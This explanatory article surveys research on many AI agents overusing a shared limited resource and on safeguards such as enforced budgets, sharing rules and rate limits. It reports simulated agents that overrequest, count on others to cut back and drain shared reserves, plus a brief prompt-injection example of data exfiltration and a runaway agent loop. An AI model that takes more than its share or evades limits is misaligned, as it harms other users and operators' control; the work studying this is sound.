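# Limiting the total resource use of many interacting AI agents

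## Many agents drawing on one limited resource

An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. The agents that organisations now use to process documents, answer customers and write code consist of a large language model and software that runs the model in a loop of planning a step, carrying it out with a tool, looking at the result and planning again. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Software is easy to copy, so one principal may run a great many agents at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this ease of copying a fundamental fact about AI systems.

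AI agents are easier to copy than the resources they need, which include computing capacity, electricity, network bandwidth and credit with paid online services. Many agents often draw on the same supply, which can run out even if each agent takes only what its task requires. The two main kinds of safeguard are limits on how much agents may request or use, and prices that give agents or their principals a reason to use less.

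### How reasonable use adds up to too much

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an organisation that gives a team of agents a shared pool of API credit (money to spend on calls to another program's service) and refills it daily. Each agent calls the service whenever a call would help with its own job, and none has a reason to save credit. The credit runs out well before the refill and every task stops, including the tasks of agents that made few calls. Physical supplies can run out in the same way, for instance when agents manage the water in a reservoir or the capacity of a transmission line.

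This is the tragedy of the commons, a name that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 with the example of herders who share a pasture. Each agent gets the full benefit of what it takes but bears only part of the damage. Suppose four agents share a resource and each can take one extra unit, which is worth 1 to the taker and does damage worth 3, spread equally over all four. The taker gains 1 and loses 0.75, so each agent is better off taking the unit, whatever the other three do. But if all four take one, each gains 1 and loses 3, which leaves it 2 worse off than if all had held back, even if no agent is faulty or hostile.

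Reid and colleagues note that classical research on commons, above all Elinor Ostrom's, found that users can sustain a shared resource under certain institutions, including monitoring, enforced quotas, and sanctions that rise with repeated offences.

The herders in Hardin's example are rivals, whereas the agents sharing the API credit all belong to one organisation, which bears the whole loss from the stoppage. The conflict still arises because each agent works towards the goal of its own task, and nobody included saving credit in that goal. A single owner can at least impose a limit on all its agents. On a platform where several organisations run agents, a limit needs rules that all of them accept, and on the open internet there may be no authority able to set one.

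### Needs, requests and consumption

In the simplest model, n agents draw on a resource with capacity C, the total amount they can safely use in one period. Each agent i has a need, d<sub>i</sub>, the amount it could use for its task. Its request, r<sub>i</sub>, is the amount it asks for. Its consumption, x<sub>i</sub>, is the amount it uses, as a meter would record it.

The amounts an agent needs, requests and consumes can differ widely. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user needs one table, the assistant requests dozens, and the user occupies at most one. Nobody else can book those tables until the assistant cancels them. A restaurant owner who sees only the bookings learns little about how many tables are needed. Sometimes the agent can't estimate its own need well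 either, since a task such as programming can turn out to be much longer than it looked.

It follows that "too much" can mean three things:

- Total need exceeds capacity (Σd<sub>i</sub> > C). This is a real shortage, and no rule can satisfy everyone.
- Total requests exceed capacity (Σr<sub>i</sub> > C). This is oversubscription, and it can occur without any shortage if agents ask for more than they need.
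- Total consumption exceeds capacity (Σx<sub>i</sub> > C). This is the event that the safeguards exist to prevent.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how agents sharing a limited resource reach a breakdown. Every agent picks the request that is best for its own task, the requests add up to more than the available amount C, and the whole group's performance falls below a failure threshold. The definition also requires that some division of the resource within C would have let the group succeed. It therefore covers failures that better coordination would have avoided, and leaves out cases where there was too little to go round. In the paper's model, an agent's benefit rises with the amount it requests. If it rose forever, no finite request would be best, so a need, in the sense used here, sets the point where the benefit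 stops rising.

Four agents will serve as the example throughout. Agents A, B, C and D need 10, 20, 40 and 60 units. That makes 130, and capacity is 100. (C on its own always stands for capacity; the third agent is always "agent C".)

Now suppose every agent has a personal ceiling of 60 units. All four obey it, but together they use 130. In general, if agent i may use at most b<sub>i</sub>, the total can reach the sum of the b<sub>i</sub>, so the ceilings guarantee that the total stays within C only if that sum is at most C.

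The effect of reaching the hundredth unit depends on the resource. If it is a daily credit and the four agents draw on it at steady rates, it runs out after about eighteen and a half hours, when each agent has received 77 per cent of what it needs for the day. A transmission line loaded beyond its rated capacity carries the extra load and heats up. The length of the period also matters, because devices on a wireless channel can average far below capacity over an hour and still overload it in the second when they all transmit.

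### Staying within the limit, and spending it well

Every safeguard has to be judged on two separate criteria, whether it provides a limit guarantee and how good its allocation is. A limit guarantee is an assurance that total consumption stays within capacity. Allocation quality is how closely the division of the resource matches the agents' true needs and the value of what they do. Three crude rules for the four agents show that a safeguard can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

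| | Need | Grant every request | Ceiling of 25 each | Largest need first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent C | 40 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Agent D | 60 | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 130 | 80 | 100 |

Granting every request meets every need but exceeds the limit. The ceiling of 25 keeps total use within the limit but leaves 20 units idle while agent C is 15 short and agent D is 35 short. Serving the largest need first uses exactly 100 units, but whether that is a good division depends on facts not in the table. It is a terrible one if agent A carries alarms and agent D makes promotional videos. There are better rules for dividing a scarce resource, and prices can also ration it, but the same two questions apply to each of these methods.

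Leaving capacity idle is a failure, as is exceeding the limit. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models both failures. Each agent decides at every step whether to request one unit, and total demand above capacity overloads the system, while demand below it wastes capacity. Agents can waste capacity even when they have accurate information. In the experiments of *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received a correct report of a success with a service that had recovered. They responded alike and competed for that service, which left capacity unused. An operator who watched only for breaches of the limit could have missed this loss.

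### When running out is a safety matter

A shortage of 30 units is a nuisance if the agents are translating brochures overnight, but dangerous if people depend on the tasks that stall. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers may have to share a single wireless channel. If they overload it, critical alerts can arrive late or not at all. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no such accident, but one would not require unusual conditions. Electric cars at charging points and drones that share a radio link face the same problem.

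Speed is another reason. Reid and colleagues call the governance of interacting agents a safety concern as well as a business one. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks. The finding concerns agent failures in general, but for a shared resource it means that agents may use up a day's allowance before anyone checks their usage.

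Another problem is that developers mostly test the safety of one system at a time. Agent D needs 60 units, so when it is tested alone with 100 available, it passes any test of resource use, as do the other three agents. Huang and colleagues conclude from their simulations that safeguards on individual agents cannot by themselves prevent failures of the group. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is also not enough for each agent to serve its principal faithfully, because the principals may want incompatible things. Four agents can exhaust a resource because each faithfully serves a different principal.

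### Bounds on each agent, and the sum they leave open

One response is to keep every agent small. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes this as a founding principle for AI design. Developers have mostly sought progress by making single models larger and more general, but Hyland and colleagues would put more effort into systems of many agents, each deliberately restricted in what it can observe, what it can do and what resources it can use. They call an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, if some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or means of action stops it from achieving all of those goals perfectly or without cost. The constraint can be hard, like a fixed computing budget or a short list of permitted tools, or soft, like a penalty for side effects.

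In an office assistant, for example, no single agent should be able to access private data, read untrusted web pages and also communicate freely with the outside world, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page could get the agent to send the data out. Splitting those powers among several agents with narrow, recorded channels between them makes the attack harder.

The wider safety case is similar. A narrow agent is easier to understand, and an inspector can check it against a short contract listing the inputs it accepts, the tools it may call and the resources it may consume. Overseers can read the messages between agents, whereas they can't read the inner workings of one huge model. When something fails, they have a better chance of tracing the fault to one component and repairing it. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal gives less general capability for each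 unit of computing and adds coordination overheads. Their position paper supports the proposal with related research and analogies with organisms, firms and markets, and reports no experiment of its own.

Most of these bounds limit what a single agent can do, not how much all the agents use in total. Agent D could still use 60 units if it were confined to one tool in a sealed environment. A limit of 100 units on the total also doesn't restrict what agent A does with its 10 units, which might be enough to delete a database.

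Making agents smaller doesn't necessarily reduce the total either. If six agents that use 10 units each replace agent D, each is modest, but the group still needs 130 units plus whatever the six use to coordinate. The number of agents can also change. Under the ceiling of 25 each, the original four used 80 units, and adding a copy of agent D raises that to 105. Johnson stresses that the ratio of capacity to the number of agents can be known before any device ships. That is reasonable for a ward with a fixed list of equipment, but much less so for software, where anyone with an account can start another copy.

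Hyland and colleagues call it "insufficient" to reason about the capabilities and goals of individual bounded agents. They ask for guardrails at several scales, and they list among the open problems a theory of how limits on the parts combine when the parts interact. Such a theory looks hard to develop for some properties. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but unsafe as a pair. One never requests a program. The other halts harmlessly by itself and makes a forbidden request only when the two run together. Resource use is a simpler case because the total is the sum of what each agent uses, whether or not the agents communicate. The difficulty is in knowing how much each agent uses and having someone in a position to act on the total.

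A central component usually limits the agents' total use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes budgets that limit one agent's spending or tool calls over a long task, and a separate "governor" that enforces a budget for the whole system. According to the survey, a governor can slow down work that agents would otherwise do in parallel, and it may create a single point of failure. Hyland and colleagues similarly worry that a coordinator with unrestricted information and authority would bring back the concentration of power that small agents were meant to avoid.

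The standard reasoning about how well limits or prices control total use rests on three assumptions, no matter who is in control. The first is that agents report their needs truthfully, so that dividing the resource by requests also divides it by need. The second is that the operator can observe both what agents request and what they consume. The third is that each agent is small and acts alone, so that none can shift the price or the shares, either by itself or in concert with others. Agent D already fits this third assumption poorly, since it has 46 per cent of all the need in the example.

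## What agents do when they are only asked to hold back

The simplest safeguard is for the operator to tell every agent that the resource is limited and ask it to stay within bounds, without enforcing anything. This takes a sentence or two in the prompt, the text that sets an agent's task, and needs no meter or governor. In the example with 100 units, it would work if agents A to D together gave up 30 of the 130 units they need. But the operator doesn't tell them how much each should give up, and each agent does better at its own task if the others make the cut.

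In 2026, several research groups published simulations of what language models do in this position or a similar one. In some of these games, an agent gains by taking too much, whatever the others do. In others, an agent gains nothing from using a crowded resource and has to guess how many others will use it.

### Five agents on one server

Huang and colleagues simulated a server with 20 TFLOPS (20 trillion calculations per second) to give out each round. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and voice, each requested between 2 and 8 TFLOPS, and the quality of their work rose with the computing power they received. If each requested 4, they would use exactly the full capacity. When the requests totaled 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. When the total, X, was more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/X)².

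The square makes this harsher than an ordinary proportional cut. Multiplying each request by 20/X would hand out exactly 20. With the square, the server hands out only 400/X, which is 16.7 when the agents request 24 in total and 10 when they request 40. Consumption therefore never exceeds capacity in this game. Excessive requests instead leave capacity unused, and half the server is idle when every agent requests the maximum.

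The researchers tried three prompts. One ranked the agent's own task quality above avoiding the throttle, another reversed the order, and the last gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, agents also received a report on the allocations and the size of the cut. None of the prompts removed the overload, but agents wasted more capacity when the prompt put their own task first than under the other two. Some agents never lowered their requests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as counting on the others to lower theirs.

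The throttling rule explains much of this. The table shows how much computing power the fifth agent receives, depending on its own request and on what the other four do.

| Each of the other four requests | Fifth agent requests 4 | Fifth agent requests 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Requesting 8 is better in every row, and this holds generally. If the others request S in total and the fifth agent requests x, a throttled server gives it 400x/(S + x)², which rises with x as long as x is smaller than S. The other four must request at least 8 between them and the fifth can't request more than 8, so a larger request always brings it more. Game theorists call requesting 8 a dominant strategy. But if all five agents do so, each receives 2, half of what they would each get by requesting 4. The throttle spreads the penalty for one agent's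 overuse over all of them. When the fifth agent goes from 4 to 8 while the others stay at 4, it gains 1.6 and each of the others loses 1.2.

An agent that puts its own task first thus has no reason to ask for less than the maximum, except its secondary goal. The overload under the system-first prompt is harder to explain, since an agent that mainly wants to avoid throttling could ask for 4 or less. One possible reason is that even a small excess triggers the throttle. Four requests of 4 and one of 5 make 21, which is over the limit, although the cut is then only about 9 per cent. The goal also concerned the total of all requests, which no single agent controls, and each agent chose its request without seeing the others'.

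The experiment was small, with three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach in general. Huang and colleagues don't name the language model in their description of it, though other experiments in the same paper used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the collective goal to the prompt reduced the overload but didn't end it, even when the prompt ranked that goal first. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need stronger coordination mechanisms or hard constraints.

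### Guessing whether the others will come

In the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, each of N people decides every week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most C of them come. No forecast can be right if they all believe it and act on it, because everyone goes when everyone expects an empty bar. In the version for AI agents, going means requesting one unit of a resource with capacity C. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and there is room, or if it holds back and the resource is overloaded. Otherwise it scores −1.

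A simple way for agents to avoid acting in step is to decide at random whether to request a place. If each of N agents independently requests one of C places with probability C/N, the average number of requests equals capacity, but chance still produces some overloads. With four agents and two places, each agent requests a place with probability 1/2, and three or more do so in 31 per cent of rounds (5/16). With three agents and one place, overloads occur in 26 per cent of rounds.

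*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* compared language models with these coin tosses in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. Groups of three or four agents shared one or two places. The agents knew the group size and capacity and saw how many had gone in the last five to ten rounds, but couldn't communicate. The larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource 72.5 per cent of the time. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so 53.8 per cent of the time. Coin tosses would have overloaded it 26 to 31 per cent of the time across all combinations of group size and capacity.

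The paper's explanation is that agents which reason alike from the same history tend to act alike, but this can't fully account for the larger models' overload rate of 72.5 per cent. If four agents with two places always made the same choice, and went half the time, they would overload the resource in half of all rounds and leave it empty in the other half. Every overloaded round has at least one more request than capacity, so agents whose requests averaged no more than capacity could overload a single place at most half the time, and two places at most two thirds of the time. In at least some runs, therefore, the larger models' requests averaged more than capacity.

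The prompts may have contributed to that. Each agent was given one of six personalities, and the optimist, for example, was told to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded. The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak evidence because the runs differed in other settings too, as the paper acknowledges. The gap between the language models and the coin tosses is wide enough to take more seriously.

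Letting the agents talk to each other may not solve the problem. In an earlier study that the paper cites, Takata and colleagues put 20 agents into a version of the game with a spatial layout and messages. The agents formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above capacity.

### When does sophistication help?

Johnson, who also co-wrote the bar study, claims more generally that whether a more sophisticated population of agents causes more or fewer overloads depends on the ratio of capacity to population, C/N. In his main experiment, seven agents compete for between one and six places. The agents run on language models small enough to fit on a device without an internet connection (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters).

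These agents are not asked to hold back or told that a limit exists. Each model receives the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A separate program, which is given the capacity, turns the prediction into a probability that demand will stay within it. The agent then acts on this forecast or against it, depending on a number that represents its disposition. Johnson made the population more sophisticated in steps, from agents that decide by independent coin tosses with probability C/N, to diverse models whose dispositions adapt to their scores, and finally to agents that can also detect and join groups with similar dispositions.

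The coin tosses caused the fewest overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents. The diverse agents that learned brought overloads close to zero once capacity was above about 60 per cent of that number. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson therefore advises that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but that with five stations it is worth paying for diverse models that learn.

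Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups that act together. When the seven agents could form groups, they usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. Three agents trying at once fit into five places but not into two. Under scarcity, splitting into groups is still better than having all seven move together, so the ability to form groups reduced overloads there, but it made them slightly worse under abundance. Johnson built this ability into the program, and he leaves open whether agents would form such groups unaided.

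The scoring rule offers another explanation. Agents score a point for staying away from an overloaded resource, so with seven agents and one place, a perfect round has one winner and six losers, while a round in which two agents try has five winners. More generally, with N agents and C places, a full round has C winners and a round with one request too many has N − C − 1. With seven agents, the overloaded round has more winners if there are one or two places, the same number if there are three, and fewer if there are four or more. This reversal is close to the crossover that Johnson found. When places are scarce, agents that learn from these scores may be learning to tolerate an overload that gives most of them a point.

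His figures for a single place fit this reading. The group-forming agents overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent if they had decided by coin toss, but those that followed their models' forecasts still won 84.2 per cent of rounds. Since at most 8.5 per cent of rounds avoided overload, about nine in ten of these wins must have come from holding back. A car that stays at home because the chargers are jammed gets no such reward, so the advice about charging stations needs a test with more realistic payoffs.

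"Sophistication" here means diversity, learning and grouping. All the models are tiny, so the results don't show how more capable language models would behave. The coin tosses that did best under scarcity are also less simple than they look, because their probability, C/N, already takes the limit into account. Cheap identical software would do as well only if somebody had set that probability correctly and every car tossed its own coin.

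### Resources that grow back

Overuse does more harm when a resource renews itself, because taking too much today also reduces what is available later. In GovSim, an early test published by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve such a resource. Other researchers have since repeated the test in several languages and added punishments. It remained unclear how scarce the resource must be before agents deplete it, and whether they could have done better under the same conditions.

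*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of the same model each manage the electricity of one member of an energy community. Each member needs 10 kWh at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so it is 2.75 kWh short, and the four together want 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. It regrows each day by rS(1 − S/K), where S is its current level, K its capacity and r the rate of regrowth. Regrowth is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The four main conditions differed only in r, which set the largest possible regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day.

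Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt also included a warning that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity for everyone. It contained no request to preserve the reserve, so the experiment tests the effect of information and self-interest rather than an appeal for restraint. Agents could switch off part of their demand, contribute some of their surplus or request less. They couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. When the reserve ran short, it supplied the same fraction of every request, and the public grid supplied the rest.

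GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near half full when regrowth could match demand, and drew it down when regrowth couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. The average round in which this happened was between 14 and 20, depending on the model.

A little restraint would have kept the reserve from running out. The agents drew 11 kWh a night and the reserve regrew 9.17 kWh, a gap of 1.83 kWh. To close it, each agent needed to cut its use by 0.46 kWh, less than 5 per cent of what it uses at night. An empty reserve regrows nothing, so the agents then had to do without the whole 11 kWh or get it elsewhere.

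Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what better planners would have done. A single planner acting for the whole group keeps the reserve healthy in every condition. So do four planners who each maximize only their own supply, provided that they value each round at 95 per cent of the one before. If they value it at only 90 per cent, they drain the reserve about as badly as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, because a selfish agent that gives later rounds enough weight also benefits from preserving the reserve. The language models behaved as if they gave later supply less weight, but they may instead have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve regrows, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes. The calculated planners are also approximations, and they plan for an endless future, whereas the runs stopped after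 24 rounds.

Greater reasoning effort helped Gemini but made no reliable difference for GPT or Grok. The shortfall is the proportion by which the reserve fell below half of the capacity left after wear, averaged over the run. In the scarcest condition, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46 to 10 per cent with greater reasoning effort.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups by having language models write strategies in advance. Each model was given an attitude such as "altruistic", "prosocial" or "selfish", described a matching strategy in words, and then turned it into code. The programs then played the game, which takes far less computation than consulting a model in every round and allowed groups of up to 256. An operator can also read such a program before using it. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini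 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

In one of their three games, n players share a resource such as a forest. In each of 20 rounds, every player takes either a restrained share, S/(2n), or an intensive share, S/n, where S is the current stock. If all players take the restrained share, they use half the stock and it grows back completely, but if all take the intensive share, they destroy it in a single round.

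The temptation to take more grows with the size of the group, because each player bears less of the damage it does. Suppose one player always takes the intensive share and all the others always show restraint. In a group of four, the stock shrinks so much that over 20 rounds that player collects only about 15 per cent more than it would have by showing restraint too. In a group of 64, its effect on the stock is tiny, and it collects nearly twice as much as it would have with restraint.

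Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when 512 users compare results and tend to copy the model and attitude of those who earn more. In larger groups, the population moved towards selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. The simulation shows what could happen if users do copy success in this way, and the researchers don't offer it as a forecast. It still suggests a weakness in asking agents to hold back, because even if an agent follows the request perfectly, its user can replace that request with another.

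The difference between collective and selfish strategies also varied by model. It was smallest for Gemini in all three games. For both Claude and Gemini, it was markedly smaller in the shared-resource game than in the other two.

### From simulated games to deployed agents

None of these experiments observed agents at work in a company or on the internet. In most of them, a handful of agents only had to decide how much to take. Deployed agents usually consume a resource while doing another task, and may use too much without considering how much they are using. The groups in the energy experiment also consisted of copies of one model, while agents that share a real service may come from many developers.

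The models are a further limitation. The named ones are small, inexpensive or superseded by the autumn of 2026, and the results show no clear trend for predicting how stronger models would behave. Larger models did worse in the bar game, though that comparison had weak controls, while more reasoning helped Gemini a great deal in the energy game. None of these experiments tried the most obvious instruction, which is to ask each agent not to exceed a specific number. An agent on the simulated server that had been asked to request at most 4 wouldn't have needed to guess what the others would do, and a capable model might well have complied.

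The incentives apply to real systems more readily than the percentages do, because on any server with the same throttling rule, an agent gets more computing power by requesting more, whichever model it runs on. A better model may be more willing to give up that gain when asked, but it is also better able to notice it. An operator who only asks agents to hold back therefore has no guarantee that total use will stay within the limit, even if most agents comply.

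Overuse without an enforced limit has occurred in at least one real case, although it involved web crawlers rather than agents like those in these games. Willis and colleagues cite reports that crawlers competing to collect training data for language models knocked some small code-hosting websites offline. The traffic resembled a deliberate attack, but the overload was accidental.

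## Demand limits and the rules for sharing out a shortage

An operator who doesn't want to rely on agents' restraint can impose a demand limit, which caps how much one agent, or all agents together, may request or consume. When total requests exceed capacity, the operator also needs a sharing rule to determine how much each agent gets. The limit and its enforcement determine whether total use stays within capacity, while the sharing rule is the main influence on how well the division matches the agents' needs.

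### What a limit can apply to

A demand limit can cap requests or consumption, for each agent or for all agents together, either over a fixed period or as a budget that agents use up. The table shows whether different limits would keep agents A to D within their capacity of 100 units a day if they lied about their needs and took as much as they could.

| Limit | Does total use stay within 100 a day? |
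|---|---|
| Each agent may request 25 a day, and nobody meters its use | No, an agent can use more than it requested |
| Each agent may consume 25 a day | Yes, as long as there are only four agents |
| Each agent may consume 30 a day | No, the total can reach 120 |
| All agents together may consume 100 a day | Yes, however many agents there are |
| Each agent may consume 175 a week | No, the total can reach 700 in one day |

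A ceiling on requests doesn't guarantee a limit on consumption, because an agent that requests 25 units may still consume 60. It works only if the operator also cuts each agent off at the amount granted. A ceiling on consumption doesn't depend on honest reports, because it applies to metered use. But the meter must be accurate, and the operator must be able to stop the supply.

A limit on total use does not determine which agents get the resource. Without a sharing rule, the agents that ask first get it. If agents C and D are the quickest, they take all 100 units, and agents A and B get nothing.

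A budget that runs down limits total use but not the rate of use. The four weekly budgets of 175 units equal seven days' capacity, or 100 units a day, yet the agents would use 130 units on Monday just by meeting their needs, and agent D would run out on Wednesday. Such a budget is better suited to limiting a bill or prepaid credit than the load on a server or power line.

If a daily limit of 100 units resets at midnight, agents can use 100 units just before midnight and another 100 just after. Many online services therefore use a "token bucket", an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. If the bucket holds s units and refills at a rate of ρ units a day, agents can use at most s + ρt units in any period of t days. A bucket that holds 100 units and refills at 100 a day still allows agents to use 200 in 24 hours, but one that holds 20 and refills at 80 a day limits them to 100.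 Anthropic uses this method to limit how fast developers can call its Claude models from their own software, according to its developer documentation, *Rate limits*.

### Dividing 100 units among requests for 130

Suppose the four agents honestly request the 10, 20, 40 and 60 units they need. Under proportional sharing, the operator multiplies every request by the same fraction, C/Σr<sub>i</sub>. Here the fraction is 100/130, so each agent gets 77 per cent of its request.

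The uniform rule instead gives agent i the smaller of its request, r<sub>i</sub>, and a common ceiling, λ, which the operator chooses so that the amounts add up to capacity. To find λ, the operator starts with equal shares of 25. Agents A and B requested less than that, so they get their 10 and 20 units, which leaves 70 for C and D. Both requested more than half of 70, so λ is 35.

Another method takes the same amount from every agent. The shortage is 30 units, so each agent loses 7.5. This is the constrained equal-distance rule, which *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) analyses together with the uniform and proportional rules. The table also includes a fixed cap of 30 units for each agent.

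| | Request | Proportional | Uniform | Equal cut | Fixed cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 7.7 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Agent B | 20 | 15.4 | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Agent C | 40 | 30.8 | 35 | 32.5 | 30 |
| Agent D | 60 | 46.2 | 35 | 52.5 | 30 |
| Total (rounded) | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The fixed cap leaves 10 units idle although agents C and D could use them. The other rules use the full capacity but divide the shortage differently. An equal cut takes away three quarters of what agent A needs but only an eighth of what agent D needs. The uniform rule puts the whole shortage on agents C and D.

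The best division depends on what an agent can do with only part of what it needs. If a task fails unless its agent gets everything it needs, proportional sharing and the equal cut use all 100 units without any task being completed, while the uniform rule lets agents A and B complete theirs. If every unit does the same amount of useful work, the three rules that use the full capacity are equally good, and the fixed cap yields 10 per cent less work. None of these rules accounts for how important a task is. If agent D carries alarms, the uniform rule still leaves it 25 units short unless the operator gives it priority.

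Economists have studied the uniform rule closely since Sprumont analyzed it in 1991. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) lists its main properties. No agent can do better without another doing worse, and no agent would rather have another's share, here because agents A and B have all they need and agents C and D have equal amounts. Under proportional sharing, agent B gets 15.4 units and would rather have agent C's 30.8, even though it would leave some unused. The uniform rule is also strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its need, whereas under proportional sharing an agent can gain by exaggerating.

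An operator with many small agents may care more about what *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) calls the equal division guarantee, which means that an agent that wants exactly an equal share receives it. With four agents and 100 units, the uniform rule gives any agent that requests 25 or less its full request, however much the others ask for, because a ceiling below 25 for each agent would leave some units unallocated. Proportional sharing does not guarantee this. If agent D raised its request from 60 to 930 units, agent A's share would fall from 7.7 to 1.

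### Lotteries and the trade between waste and overbooking

A lottery suits tasks that are useless without their full amount. The operator draws the agents in random order and grants each request in full if it still fits. For the four agents, there are three possible outcomes:

- In one draw out of six, agents C and D come first and use exactly 100 units, and agents A and B get nothing.
- In five draws out of twelve, agents A, B and C win and use 70 units.
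- In the other five, agents A, B and D win and use 90 units.

Under the lottery, total use never exceeds 100 units and averages only 83.3. If each task needs its full amount, the lottery still completes an average of 2.8 tasks a day, compared with two under the uniform rule. Agent D averages 35 units a day under both rules, but the lottery gives it 60 units on seven days out of twelve and nothing on the other five. This suits a video that can wait but not alarms.

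An operator could also admit each agent at random, independently of the rest. This requires no central draw, but any chance of admission above zero leaves some risk that total use will exceed capacity. If each agent has a 10 in 13 chance of admission, average use is 100 units, and the total exceeds capacity on 56 per cent of days. Reducing the chance to one half lowers that to 19 per cent but also cuts average use to 65 units.

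Personal ceilings involve the same trade-off between waste and overbooking, which means promising more than capacity because not everyone is expected to use their full allowance. The safe ceiling of 25 each uses only 80 units on a normal day. A ceiling of 30 raises that to 90, but the total stays below 100 only because agents A and B need so little. A ceiling of 35 would use all 100 units on a normal day, but demand could reach 140 on a bad one.

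The uniform rule avoids this trade-off by calculating a new ceiling from each day's requests, so the operator must collect every request before granting any. When agents arrive at different times, the operator must either reserve some resources for later arrivals or take resources from agents already working.

A common compromise is to let individual limits add up to more than the total limit, while strictly enforcing the total. Anthropic allows this when a customer divides its account into workspaces and sets a limit for each, but the limit for the whole organisation always applies. In the company's example, an organisation may send 40,000 tokens a minute (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process) and restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. Because the workspace limits can exceed the total, no workspace is guaranteed its full allowance.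 Anthropic also describes the limits it sets for customers as maximums, not guaranteed minimums.

### Enforcing a limit on a language model

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount how two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The engineers had set no budget and learned of the loop from a bill for $47,000. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent's task a contract that specifies the inputs, the output, the permitted tools, the resource budget, a time limit, the success criteria and the conditions that end the work. The budget sets a separate limit on each of several resources, such as tokens, web searches, computing time and money, and the agent must not exceed any of them. An agent that runs out of web searches therefore has to stop even if it has plenty of tokens left.

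A contract can impose soft and hard limits. For a soft limit, the prompt includes the remaining budget so that the agent can economise. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often overran tight budgets, so they add a hard limit, enforced by a monitor outside the agent that checks consumption after every action and halts the agent once it has used up its budget. Anthropic offers developers both kinds. Its *Task budgets* describes an advisory token allowance with a running countdown that the model sees. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) describes the hard limit, which caps the cost of a whole session, including every thread within it.

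An agent can exceed even a hard limit, because the monitor usually receives the token count for a model call only after the call has ended. The monitor can block the next call but can't keep the current one within budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

If a single call can use up to m units, an agent with a budget of b may end just below b + m. The overshoot can be larger when several agents share a total, since all of them may be in the middle of a call when total use nears the limit. With four agents, calls of up to 5 units each and a limit of 100, consumption can come close to 120. To prevent this, the monitor has to reserve 5 units for every call in progress and refuse a new call if its reservation would bring the total used and reserved above 100. This guarantees that consumption stays within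 the limit, provided the operator can cap the length of a call, but some reserved capacity sits idle whenever calls use less than 5 units.

Companies that run the models themselves can count usage sooner. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company counts each call against the customer's limit as the larger of two numbers, the maximum answer length the customer declared and an estimate based on the request. An agent that declares far more than it needs therefore uses up its allowance on text the model never writes. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so declaring a high maximum doesn't use up any of the customer's allowance.

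Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Without a contract, the pair had up to six rounds of revision and no token limit. With one, they had up to three rounds, 50,000 tokens and regular reminders of what remained. Average use fell by 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60 to 52.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

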